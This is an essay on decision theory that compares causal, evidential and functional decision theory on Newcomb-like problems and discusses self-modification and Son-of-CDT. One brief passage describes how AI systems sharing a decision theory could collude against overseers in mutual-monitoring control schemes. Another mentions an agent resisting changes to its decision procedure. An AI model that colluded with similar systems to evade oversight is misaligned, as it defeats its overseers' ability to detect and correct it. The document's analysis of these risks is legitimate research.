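# Should an aligned AI be a causal decision theorist? Son-of-CDT and self-modification under different decision theories

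## Three decision theories and the problems that separate them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. For people who build artificial intelligence (AI), one practical question is whether a system's rule for turning goals into choices would still matter if they could give it the right goals.

An AI system is *aligned* when the goals it pursues serve human interests. To act on those goals, it also needs a decision theory, which here means a rule that takes an agent's goals and beliefs and returns a choice. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) presents the study of such rules as necessary for aligning systems smarter than humans. A very powerful system that chose badly at a critical moment could do great damage even with good goals. The main reason to doubt that this study is necessary is that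 software may be capable of *self-modification*, meaning any act by which an agent causes a different program to make its later decisions. An aligned system with a poor rule might install a better one, and agents that follow causal decision theory, one of the leading theories, would want to do so in many situations.

### Expected utility and the meaning of "if"

Yudkowsky notes in *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* that almost all decision theories rest on expected utility and differ over how to calculate it. Utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an act, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if it performs the act, and adds up the results.

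Decision theories disagree about how to interpret the "if" in "the probability of an outcome if I act." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. This ignores the fact that studying raises his chance of passing. Everyone in the debate agrees that he should compare the probability of passing if he studies with the probability of passing if he does not, and every theory gives him the same advice.

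Under **evidential decision theory (EDT)**, the "if" is an ordinary conditional probability. The agent chooses the act *a* that maximizes

Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given the news that the agent does *a*. An EDT agent picks the act that it would be happiest to learn it had chosen.

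Under **causal decision theory (CDT)**, only the effects of the act count. The agent maximizes

Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It requires a graph of the situation with arrows from causes to effects. To work out do(*a*), the agent sets its act to *a* as if from outside, recalculates the probability of everything the act affects, and leaves all other probabilities unchanged. Correlations that the act does not produce therefore don't affect the sum.

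*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) shows how much the two readings can differ, using the example of an agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Given that she took the $1, the conditional probability that she had a good reason is high. For example, a stranger nearby might have been paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But in the counterfactual where she takes the $1 instead of the $100, she is just $99 poorer.

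Yudkowsky and Soares, then both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a third theory, **functional decision theory (FDT)**. Its followers maximize

Σ P(o | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) × U(o)

Here P is the agent's beliefs, G is its graph of what depends on what, and x is what it has observed. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of the agent's decision function, the mathematical function that its reasoning computes. A CDT agent imagines changing its physical act, while an FDT agent imagines changing the function's output and everything that depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one displays 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, so will the other, although no signal passes between them. They call this relation "subjunctive dependence" and concede that nobody yet knows how to draw G in general.

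FDT is one of the **logical decision theories (LDT)**, which count the logical effects of a decision as well as its causal ones. Arbital's *Logical decision theories* summarizes their common rule as "Decide as though you determine the logical output of your decision algorithm."

The three formulas give the same answer for most decisions. They can give different answers only when the act correlates with something it does not cause. These decisions are called *Newcomb-like problems*, after Newcomb's problem, the first and most famous of them.

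### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already examined the agent. It put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing, and then left. The agent knows all of this.

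For an EDT agent, one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there and two-boxing is strong evidence that it is not:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the EDT agent takes one box. A CDT agent starts from the fact that its choice cannot alter what the predictor did earlier. Let p be its probability that the opaque box is full. Since p stays the same whichever act the agent imagines, the sums are:

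- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher for every value of p, so the CDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor can anticipate this choice, so it will usually have left the opaque box empty.

An FDT agent takes one box and calculates the same totals as the EDT agent, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. It treats the predictor's model of it as running the same decision function, so when it imagines a different output, it also imagines a different prediction. One might object that an FDT agent knows it is a one-boxer, is therefore nearly certain that the million is in place, and so should take the extra thousand too. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the agent does not hold that near-certainty constant when it considers two-boxing. If its function output two-boxing,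 the predictor would almost surely have left the box empty. The argument does not require backward causation.

Philosophers have argued over the right choice ever since. Those who favor one box point out that one-boxers leave rich. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists usually reply that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality, so the winnings don't show which act was rational. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that someone could construct a problem to reward any rule, even picking the first option alphabetically. They deny that Newcomb's problem is of that type, because the predictor reacts only to the choice it foresees, not to the reasoning behind it. Their reply answers the charge of unfairness, but it gives a two-boxer standing in front of the boxes no reason to think that leaving $1,000 behind will make him richer.

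Like the student in the bad argument about the exam, the two-boxer argues that one act is better whatever the facts are. Such reasoning is sound only if the facts are independent of the act, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the split between the theories to two meanings of "independent". The contents of the opaque box are causally independent of the choice, which is enough for CDT, but not probabilistically independent of it, as EDT requires.

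In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) defends two-boxing and blames the long stalemate over Newcomb's problem on how vaguely it is described. He describes versions that an experimenter with enough money could run today. In these, the predictor sorts participants into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and goes by what most people in each category have done before. Neal thinks a mechanism this ordinary makes it plain that a participant should take both boxes. His cases strengthen the causal intuition, but a convinced evidentialist can still apply the same calculation to them.

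### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents in separate rooms each choose to cooperate or defect. Each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the cooperator receives 0. In the twin version, each agent knows that the other reasons exactly as it does.

A CDT agent assigns some probability q to its twin cooperating, and uses the same q for both of its options because nothing done in one room affects the other. Cooperating is worth 2q, and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 2q + 1. Defecting is worth 1 more for any q, so the agent defects. Its twin reasons the same way, and each gets 1. An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence of its twin's choice, and in this case the evidence is conclusive. It therefore compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates. An FDT agent also cooperates,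 reasoning that a single function produces both choices and that the only open question is which output that function gives.

The philosopher David Lewis observed in 1979 that this is a version of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the opaque box. The twin case is harder to dismiss as a trick because it has no predictor handing out prizes, only another player facing the same decision.

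*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a programming example to identify where CDT and FDT disagree. Suppose both players run the same source code, which a compiler turns into a working program on each machine. Changing the compiled program on one machine leaves the other player's behavior as it was, whereas changing how the source code compiles everywhere changes both players' behavior together. The CDT agent's graph can represent the first kind of change, while the FDT agent reasons about the second.

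### The smoking lesion

FDT and EDT agree on the two problems so far, but they disagree on the smoking lesion. In this problem's imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. Some people have a lesion that both makes them love smoking and causes cancer, so smokers get cancer far more often than other people. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of people with the lesion develop a fatal cancer, and 1% of people without it do. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000.

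If she treats smoking as a sure sign of the lesion, her EDT calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem. Refraining is worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, so she refrains. A CDT agent smokes because smoking adds $1,000 and does not change the probability of cancer. An FDT agent also smokes. The lesion, unlike a predictor, does not model the agent's reasoning and act on the result, so the cancer does not depend on what her decision function returns.

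Statisticians call this pattern confounding. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the contrast in terms of a population. An EDT agent compares the people who actually smoke with those who do not, while a CDT agent compares a world in which everyone smokes with a world in which nobody does. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of smoking, so most writers take the case as a point against EDT.

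The smoking lesion problem is a weaker objection to EDT than it looks. The lesion works by making people want to smoke, so an agent who notices that she wants a cigarette already has the evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no more. Philosophers call this the "tickle defense" of EDT, and an EDT agent who reasons this way smokes. (Yudkowsky and Soares remark that the versions of EDT that rely on it also two-box in Newcomb's problem.) Also, if everyone in the population followed EDT and refrained, smoking and the lesion would no longer correlate, and the statistics the agent relies on would be false. Yudkowsky and Soares, who have no stake in defending EDT, call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. It remains in use mainly because it shows in a few lines how an act can be evidence of an outcome without causing it.

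The standard verdicts are as follows.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Twin Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain (smoke, with the tickle defense) | Smoke |

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

An agent can also choose a *policy*, which specifies what it would do in response to each thing it might observe. Choosing a policy leads to a different result in a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million if and only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it there, will leave the $1,000 behind. CDT and EDT agents who see the million take both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. The predictor usually foresees this, so they average $11,000. An agent with the policy "leave the thousand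 if the million is there, take it if not" averages $990,010.

MacDermott and colleagues stress that the agent must judge the policy as if it had not yet looked. Once it takes the full box as given, the best policy is again to take both. They call this "updatelessness". It is central to *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which tells an agent to choose the whole policy that is best as judged before its observations and then carry it out. FDT is updateless too, but policy selection alone does not account for all of FDT's choices. In their comparison, an updateless version of CDT takes one box in both forms of Newcomb's problem, because an agent's policy can causally influence a later prediction, but it still defects against its twin.

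### Why software meets these problems

Few people ever face a near-perfect prediction of their behavior or an exact copy of themselves, but AI systems are more likely to. MacDermott and colleagues note that other agents can copy or inspect a system's source code or its model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behavior), and they expect that such systems will often face situations like those in the thought experiments. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) adds that someone can run many copies of an AI, erase its memory, or observe what it does in a simulated environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes Newcomb-like problems in general as cases where the world contains several "approximately you-shaped pieces", and such pieces are easy to create in software.

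Near-copies are already common. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, observe that AI agents that interact often run on the same model family, partly because users favor the few most capable models. Even models from different companies make similar errors and approach strategic choices in similar ways. Standard game theory assumes that separate players decide independently, and Kundu and colleagues doubt that this assumption is safe in an economy of AI agents.

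The twin dilemma also matters for safety. Some proposals for controlling AI have several systems police each other, in the hope that each will do best by reporting the others. MacDermott and colleagues warn that such proposals rely on mutual defection. Agents whose decision theory leads them to cooperate with similar agents could collude against their overseers instead.

Software also complicates the CDT verdict on Newcomb's problem. Neal argues that predicting a person's choice nearly perfectly would require simulating her thoughts, which is far beyond present technology. The participant could not tell whether she was the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice does cause the box to be full or empty, so Neal concludes that even a CDT agent should take one box. Simulating a program only requires running its code a second time, and *Recursive Joint Simulation in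 Games* notes that a sufficiently realistic test can leave an AI unsure whether it is in a simulation. The two-boxing verdict in the table therefore applies to an agent that is confident it is not in the predictor's simulation. The agent has no reason to doubt this if the predictor relies on statistics or analyzes the code without running it.

None of this depends on perfect prediction. Neal works out the threshold for Newcomb's problem. With a predictor of accuracy R, an EDT agent takes one box whenever

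R × $1,000,000 > $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

which holds for any R above 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. Many philosophers set R at 0.9, where one-boxing is worth $900,000 to an EDT agent and two-boxing $101,000. A CDT agent that knows it is not a simulation takes both boxes at every level of accuracy. The threshold depends on the stakes. If the large prize is only ten times the small one, it rises to 0.55, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above an EDT agent cooperates only if it thinks the other player is more than 75% likely to match its choice. For an FDT agent too, an unreliable predictor weakens the link between choice and prediction without breaking it, much as an occasional fault in one calculator leaves its display a good guide to what the other will show.

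The relevant accuracy is the one an agent should expect in its own case, given everything it knows about itself. Neal's example is a philosophy graduate student who used to be a military intelligence officer. A predictor could be right about 99% of philosophy students and still predict her no better than chance. If she suspects this, she can infer little from her choice about what is in the box. A program facing another run of its own code on the same inputs has much less reason to think it is an exception.

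## Why a causal decision theorist would replace itself, and whether that counts against the theory

A CDT agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because the predictor has already acted by the time the agent chooses. An agent that hears about the problem before the predictor examines it can still affect the prediction, so CDT gives it a strong reason to turn itself into a one-boxer.

### Binding oneself before the prediction

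A CDT agent judges rewriting its own program as it judges any other act, by what it would cause. Suppose the agent can rewrite itself the day before the predictor examines it. If it leaves its program alone, it expects to take both boxes and the predictor to probably foresee this, so it expects $11,000. If it installs a program that takes only the opaque box, the predictor will find that program and put the million in the box with a probability of 99%, so the agent expects $990,000. Since the rewrite causes the improvement, a CDT agent that values every dollar equally would pay up to $979,000 for the opportunity.

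Whatever the predictor's accuracy, this gain equals the expected payoff an EDT agent assigns to one-boxing minus the expected payoff it assigns to two-boxing. So a CDT agent with enough notice will bind itself to one-boxing in exactly the cases where an EDT agent would one-box. Once the predictor has left, the gain disappears. The agent now calculates that one-boxing would cost it $1,000, so it would pay up to that amount to stop anyone from binding it.

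Binding itself can also help an agent when the predictor is just a good judge of character. In a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy offers a ride to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival, though she will have no way to enforce payment. For the agent, being left to die is equivalent to losing $1,000,000. A CDT agent knows that once it is safe it will gain nothing by paying, so it cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave without it. If it could bind itself to paying while still in the desert, its expected loss would fall from $990,000 to $10,990.

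Two-boxers accept this. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, himself a two-boxer, calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction is made should do so.

### An agent before and after copying

The twin Prisoner's Dilemma shows more clearly how the agent's advice to itself changes over time. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a case with four steps:

1. A CDT agent has an opportunity to rewrite itself.
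2. Someone copies the agent.
3. Each of the two resulting agents has an opportunity to rewrite itself.
4. The two play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other.

The payoffs are the same as before. At step 1, whatever program the agent installs will end up in both players. If it remains a CDT agent, both will defect and it will get 1. If it becomes a cooperator, both will cooperate and it will get 2, so it rewrites itself as a cooperator.

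If the agent misses that opportunity and reaches step 3 unchanged, nothing it does can causally affect the other agent any more. Staying as it is and defecting therefore looks better by 1, as in the ordinary twin dilemma. It declines to rewrite itself, the other agent declines for the same reason, and each gets 1. Both know that they are doing the same calculation and will reach the same answer, but neither uses this knowledge when comparing its options.

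At step 1, the agent has to stop using CDT both for its move in the game and for the decision at step 3 about whether to rewrite itself again. If it changed only its move and still used CDT for the later decision, then at step 3 it would undo the change, because defecting would again look better by 1.

Soares and Fallenstein explain the reversal with the idea of an **optimization target**, which is the combination of an agent's preferences and its method of constructing counterfactuals. To identify the best available act, an agent needs both preferences and a way to work out what would happen if it acted differently. At step 1, the agent considers the causal effects of a change made at step 1, which include what both players will do, but at step 3 it considers the effects of a change made at step 3, which include what only one player will do. Its optimization target has therefore changed,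 even though its preferences have not. At step 1 the agent can foresee this change and would accept some loss to prevent it by installing a successor that keeps the earlier target, known as Son-of-CDT.

Soares and Fallenstein use this case to argue that programmers can't leave decision theory to the system itself. An intelligent agent has incentives to get better at hitting its current target but none to change that target, and at step 3 it would resist an attempt to turn it into a cooperator. They conclude that giving a system the right preferences is not enough if its target is wrong.

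A causal decision theorist can describe the same facts more favorably. Between steps 1 and 3 the agent loses the power to determine what both players do, and a sensible agent's choices should reflect what it can do. This is a fair account of each step on its own, but the steps are odd in combination, because the agent would give up as much as 1 unit at step 1 to install a cooperative program and the same amount at step 3 to keep that program out.

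### Theories that do not recommend themselves

Philosophers noticed this instability well before anyone applied it to AI. Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision problem, so any decision theory can be applied to the question of whether to follow it. CDT is "unstable under reflection" or "not self-recommending", terms that *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* takes from Skyrms and from Christopher Meacham's 2010 work. A theory without this defect is called reflectively stable.

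Simon Burgess argued in 2004 that a CDT agent should pay for opportunities to precommit. The same year, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne discussed "binding". As Schwarz explains their term, an agent that binds itself turns its future self into something like an automaton, which carries out the plan without weighing its goals and information. On this understanding, a bound agent that leaves the $1,000 behind has not decided to leave it, so a causal decision theorist can approve of the binding without approving of one-boxing as a choice.

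Others concluded, more radically, that agents should choose whole policies in the first place. David Gauthier advocated this in 1994, and Soares and Fallenstein trace the policy selection in UDT partly to his work. They also note that Meacham proposed a similar procedure.

Both sides thus agreed that the instability exists but disagreed about its significance. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Burgess accepts that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time, and James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, told them in a 2015 conversation that he does too.

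### Rational acts and useful dispositions

Yudkowsky and Soares reject this position and expect the correct decision theory to recommend its own use. If following a theory means abandoning it as soon as possible, they argue, the theory deserves some credit for revealing its own flaws, but it is not a strong candidate for the standard of rational choice. They also think that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should be rational to behave as if one had precommitted, without spending the effort and resources to do it.

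Their most vivid argument is about a beloved daughter. Followers of all three theories can agree that it would be great news to hear that she follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. If CDT were nevertheless correct, her parents would have a reason to hide decision theory textbooks from her, in case she became rational and did worse.

Parfit had already argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a theory could be true even if it tells people to believe some other theory instead. He called such a theory *self-effacing*. He imagined a Satan who knows which theory of rationality is best and causes belief in it to have bad effects, by that theory's own standard. Everyone would then have reason to believe a different theory, even though the original would still be the best one.

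He also gave a more realistic example, taken from the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed robber threatens a man's children to make him open his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly but severely irrational, and threats become useless because they no longer influence what he does. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational, even though it is lucky for him that he does it.

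The example separates the question of which act is rational from that of which disposition is useful. Schwarz makes the same distinction in Newcomb's problem. He holds that taking both boxes is rational, but grants that nearly everyone who irrationally takes one box ends up with a million dollars. A causal decision theorist who agrees can share the wish about the daughter, because a profitable disposition would be good for her, just as having the drug would be good for the man in the robbery.

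Parfit's cases show that a theory isn't wrong merely because it would have its followers replace it. But they don't settle whether CDT is a true theory in unfortunate circumstances or a false theory in ordinary ones. The drug in the robbery story helps because the man would otherwise respond to threats. A man who predictably refused threats because he saw that refusing was the better policy would not need the drug, provided the robber could tell what he was like. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly claim that FDT agents in general don't need special rituals to precommit, because they already act as they would have precommitted to act. This returns to the original dispute over whether such a man is rational or merely has a lucky habit of mind.

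### Fair and unfair problems

An agent's wish to replace itself is not always evidence of a mistake. If a mind reader offered $1,000,000 to anyone who follows EDT, CDT and FDT agents would both want to become EDT agents, and nobody would take this to refute either CDT or FDT. Someone could contrive a problem to reward any decision rule, so Yudkowsky and Soares compare theories only on what they informally call **fair problems**, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem.

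The mind reader's offer is unfair because it rewards a decision procedure regardless of what the agent does. It would be just as unfair, when people face some other choice, to pay those who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Newcomb's problem itself is fair by this standard, since its predictor responds only to the choice she foresees.

The definition has a gap, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. Suppose someone owns a copy of a particular FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the act, yet the game seems unfair to this FDT agent, which always loses while agents with other theories may escape. To compare it with a CDT agent, one should look at how the CDT agent does in a matching game with a copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how to construct such matching games in general, so their claim that FDT does at least as well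 as its rivals in all fair problems rests on the cases they have tried.

Causal decision theorists apply a different test of fairness. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978, and David Lewis in 1981, that Newcomb-like problems unfairly punish rational behavior. Joyce argues that an agent should not be blamed for landing in a situation that penalizes rational dispositions. Schwarz notes in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* that the predictor usually gives EDT agents a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and CDT agents a choice between nothing and $1,000. The CDT agent takes the better of its two options, while the EDT agent takes the worse. On this view, the difference in their winnings comes from the options the predictor gave them and is little evidence of how well they chose.

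One side calls a problem fair if agents who act alike are treated alike, while the other calls it fair if agents have the same options when they choose. Newcomb's problem fails the second test if the predictor is reliable, because she fills the box according to the choice she foresees. If a CDT agent and an EDT agent regularly faced the same boxes, she would be wrong about one of them.

Joyce defends his position by comparing one-boxing to refraining from smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Refraining is clearly irrational, he argues, because it has no effect on the lesion, and one-boxing similarly has no effect on the box. Yudkowsky replied in 2010 with a thought experiment in which a CDT agent is offered two binding contracts, one that commits her, before the prediction, to one-boxing and one that commits her, before the cancer spreads, to not smoking. She would eagerly sign the first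 but reject the second, so the two problems differ by her own theory's standards. A causal decision theorist can agree but reply that the first contract is valuable only because the agent signs it early enough to influence the predictor, and that the analogy holds after the prediction.

### Losing money voluntarily

The complaint about bad options works only if the agent really had bad options. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent never volunteers to lose money. If it expects the opaque box to be empty, it will refuse to pay more than $1,000 to play. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which the agent can walk away at no cost and still chooses to lose money.

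In the "Adversarial Offer", a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time, so whichever box the buyer takes has a 25% chance of containing $3. A box is therefore worth $0.75 on average to whoever buys it, and because buying one means an expected loss of $0.25, an EDT agent buys neither.

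A CDT buyer calculates differently, because he cannot affect what the seller did yesterday. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy nothing, box 1 or box 2. Each box contains money unless she predicted that he would buy it, so box 1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. Since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, these two probabilities add up to at least 1, so one of them must be one half or more. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box, so he buys it. Once he has, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

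The second version turns the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to call off the sale for $0.20. The buyer could keep his money by refusing both offers. But on Monday a CDT buyer treats his Tuesday choice as something to predict. He expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays $0.20 to call off the sale.

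Oesterheld and Conitzer attribute this loss to the buyer following CDT on Tuesday. An agent that followed EDT on Monday but knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay. They stipulate that the buyer cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday, but he would do no better if he could. The seller has already filled the boxes, so a CDT agent rewriting itself on Monday would conclude that one of them is worth at least $1.50 and bind itself to buying it. To protect itself by self-modification, it would have to act before Sunday.

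The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance, which weakens the defense that nobody could predict a CDT agent well enough. If she is right with probability ½ + ε, she profits from any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). A seller who is right 55% of the time could put in $2.10. The buyer would expect to gain at least $0.05, while the seller would earn about $0.055 per sale on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program, a seller with its source code can predict it perfectly.

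Tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict would help the buyer, but ordinary CDT never gives him a reason to prefer it. At best, he is indifferent between tossing the coin and buying the box that looks better. The seller can also discourage coin tosses by emptying both boxes if she sees him toss a coin.

Yudkowsky and Soares find that CDT similarly fails to value randomness in a problem called Death in Damascus. Death, a perfect predictor, will be wherever the agent is tomorrow, whether it stays in Damascus or flees to Aleppo. For $1, the agent can buy a truly random coin that would give it a 50% chance of escape. The CDT agent declines because it evaluates each city as if Death's location were independent of its final choice, and so acts as if it already had an even chance of surviving.

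In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz replies that the Adversarial Offer refutes only one version of CDT, in which the agent relies on the probabilities it had before deliberating. In the version he prefers, an option is rational only if it still maximizes expected utility once the agent takes into account that it is choosing it. Buying either box fails this test, because deciding to buy a box is evidence that it is empty. Buying nothing also fails, because both boxes are then probably full. The agent should therefore remain undecided until something other than a rational choice determines what it does. If the seller cannot predict which option that will be, the agent makes a profit on average, does better than an EDT agent, and has no reason to pay on Monday.

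If the seller can foresee how the agent's indecision will end, the problem has no stable solution. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, though he could also understand the view that no option is permissible and none is forbidden. His reply answers the charge that CDT positively endorses a sure loss. It is least satisfying for software, because a seller who has a deterministic program's source code can foresee how the program's indecision will end.

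### Plans and the acts that carry them out

The sale with the opt-out belongs to a larger family of cases in which a CDT agent's individual choices add up to a bad plan. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, another of Schwarz's posts, examines one that the philosopher Arif Ahmed calls Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is now empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if a very reliable predictor foresaw one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing what is in the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. Betting on accuracy wins $25 or loses $75, and betting on error wins $75 or loses $25. The four possible plans have these totals:

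| Plan | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on accuracy | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on error | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet on accuracy | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet on error | $175 | −$25 |

At the second stage a CDT agent trusts the predictor and bets on accuracy. Knowing this in advance, it may take either one box or two at the first stage, depending on what it believes the prediction was. If it takes one box, it would have made more in both columns by taking two and betting on error. If it takes two, it would have made more in both columns by taking one and betting on error. Ahmed concludes that CDT undermines the best argument for it. The simplest case for two-boxing is that nobody should choose an act they know is worse than some alternative, and he thinks that whatever supports this principle also supports it for sequences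 of acts.

Schwarz denies this, arguing that an agent controls only its present act at any moment and should treat its later acts like those of another person. Two players who both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma would each have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. Likewise, the agent at the first stage cannot bring about a plan that its later self will not carry out.

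Being able to bind one's future choices can even be harmful. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz adds a coin whose outcome the predictor cannot foresee. His preferred version of CDT selects the best of the stable options. An agent that follows it one stage at a time takes one box, bets that the prediction was accurate and gets $125. If the agent had to choose a complete plan, the only stable one would be to toss the coin and bet that the prediction was wrong, which is worth $75 on average. The agent should therefore refuse to bind itself and leave its later choices to CDT, so the theory does not always favor binding.

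Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* presents a harder case for Schwarz. The agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a bill for $100 in the one before. Suppose the agent holds A. If it expects to keep A, then B probably contains $100, and if it expects to switch to B, then A probably contains the bill. Either way B looks $100 better, so the agent pays the $60. The predictor foresaw this, so B is empty, and the agent could have had an empty box for free by not switching.

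Schwarz admits that this looks worse than the Adversarial Offer. He says Gallow compares the agent's successive selves to people who each act sensibly but together ruin a shared resource. Schwarz doubts the comparison, because such tragedies require people with different aims, and here both selves want the same total payoff. He prefers to say that the setup, like Newcomb's problem, disfavors CDT agents by giving them worse boxes.

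Inconsistency over time may not be unique to CDT. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, under the assumptions about belief that make these charges succeed against CDT and EDT, every decision theory that satisfies a certain pair of attractive postulates faces a similar charge. If that is right, a critic of CDT needs to show that some better theory can reject one of those postulates without unacceptable consequences.

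Schwarz's defense depends on the premise that an agent cannot choose its future acts. That is roughly true of people. A program that can rewrite itself has much more control over its future acts, so it can actually choose a plan. Schwarz can still maintain that CDT correctly identifies the rational act at each moment, but he agrees that an agent with this control should use it when it faces a future Newcomb's problem.

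## Son-of-CDT, the agent a causal decision theorist would build

A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem once can turn itself into a one-boxer. An agent with a long and varied future has a harder task, because it does not know which predictors, copies and bargaining partners it will meet. It needs a successor that will do well against all of them, as judged by CDT at the time of the modification. Logical decision theorists call this successor Son-of-CDT.

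### The definition

The *cutoff*, T, is the moment at which the original agent (the parent) chooses its successor. At T the parent can install any program π, and it installs the one that maximizes

Σ P_T(o | do(run π from T on)) × U(o)

P_T stands for the parent's beliefs at the cutoff, and U is its utility function, as before. This is the ordinary CDT formula applied to the act of installing a program. Since a program fixes a response to everything the successor might observe, the parent chooses a policy for its whole future at once.

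Instead of writing out all those responses, the parent can install a short rule that repeats the calculation later. When an observation arrives, the successor finds the program that would have scored highest at T and responds as that program would. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes the successor as an agent that judges every later act by the causal counterfactual its parent constructed at T.

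Son-of-CDT resembles the updateless CDT that MacDermott and colleagues compare with FDT. Updateless CDT chooses policies but keeps a physical notion of causation. Defining son-of-CDT therefore only requires working out what would happen if a machine ran a different program. This avoids an unsolved problem in FDT, which is how to work out what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output.

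### Where the cutoff comes from

Installing a program changes the probabilities of the things it affects and leaves all others alone. Let M be someone's prediction of what the successor will do. If M is not an effect of the installation, then

P_T(M | do(run π from T on)) = P_T(M)

for every program π, and the parent treats the prediction like yesterday's weather. If M is an effect of the installation, its probability varies with π, and the parent selects a program partly for its influence on M. The best program therefore treats a prediction as depending on its choice only if the prediction is causally downstream of the cutoff. The parent does not add this as a special exception, since it follows from what "do" means.

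In *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, Yudkowsky puts the cutoff at 7am and summarizes the result as "LDT about correlations formed after 7am, CDT about correlations formed before 7am".

*Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) represents Newcomb's problem as a program that runs the agent's policy twice, once to make the prediction and once to make the choice. An FDT agent considers changes to both runs, while a CDT agent standing in front of the boxes overrides only the second. The post compares this override to a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the agent's hardware at the last moment, which the predictor could not have foreseen.

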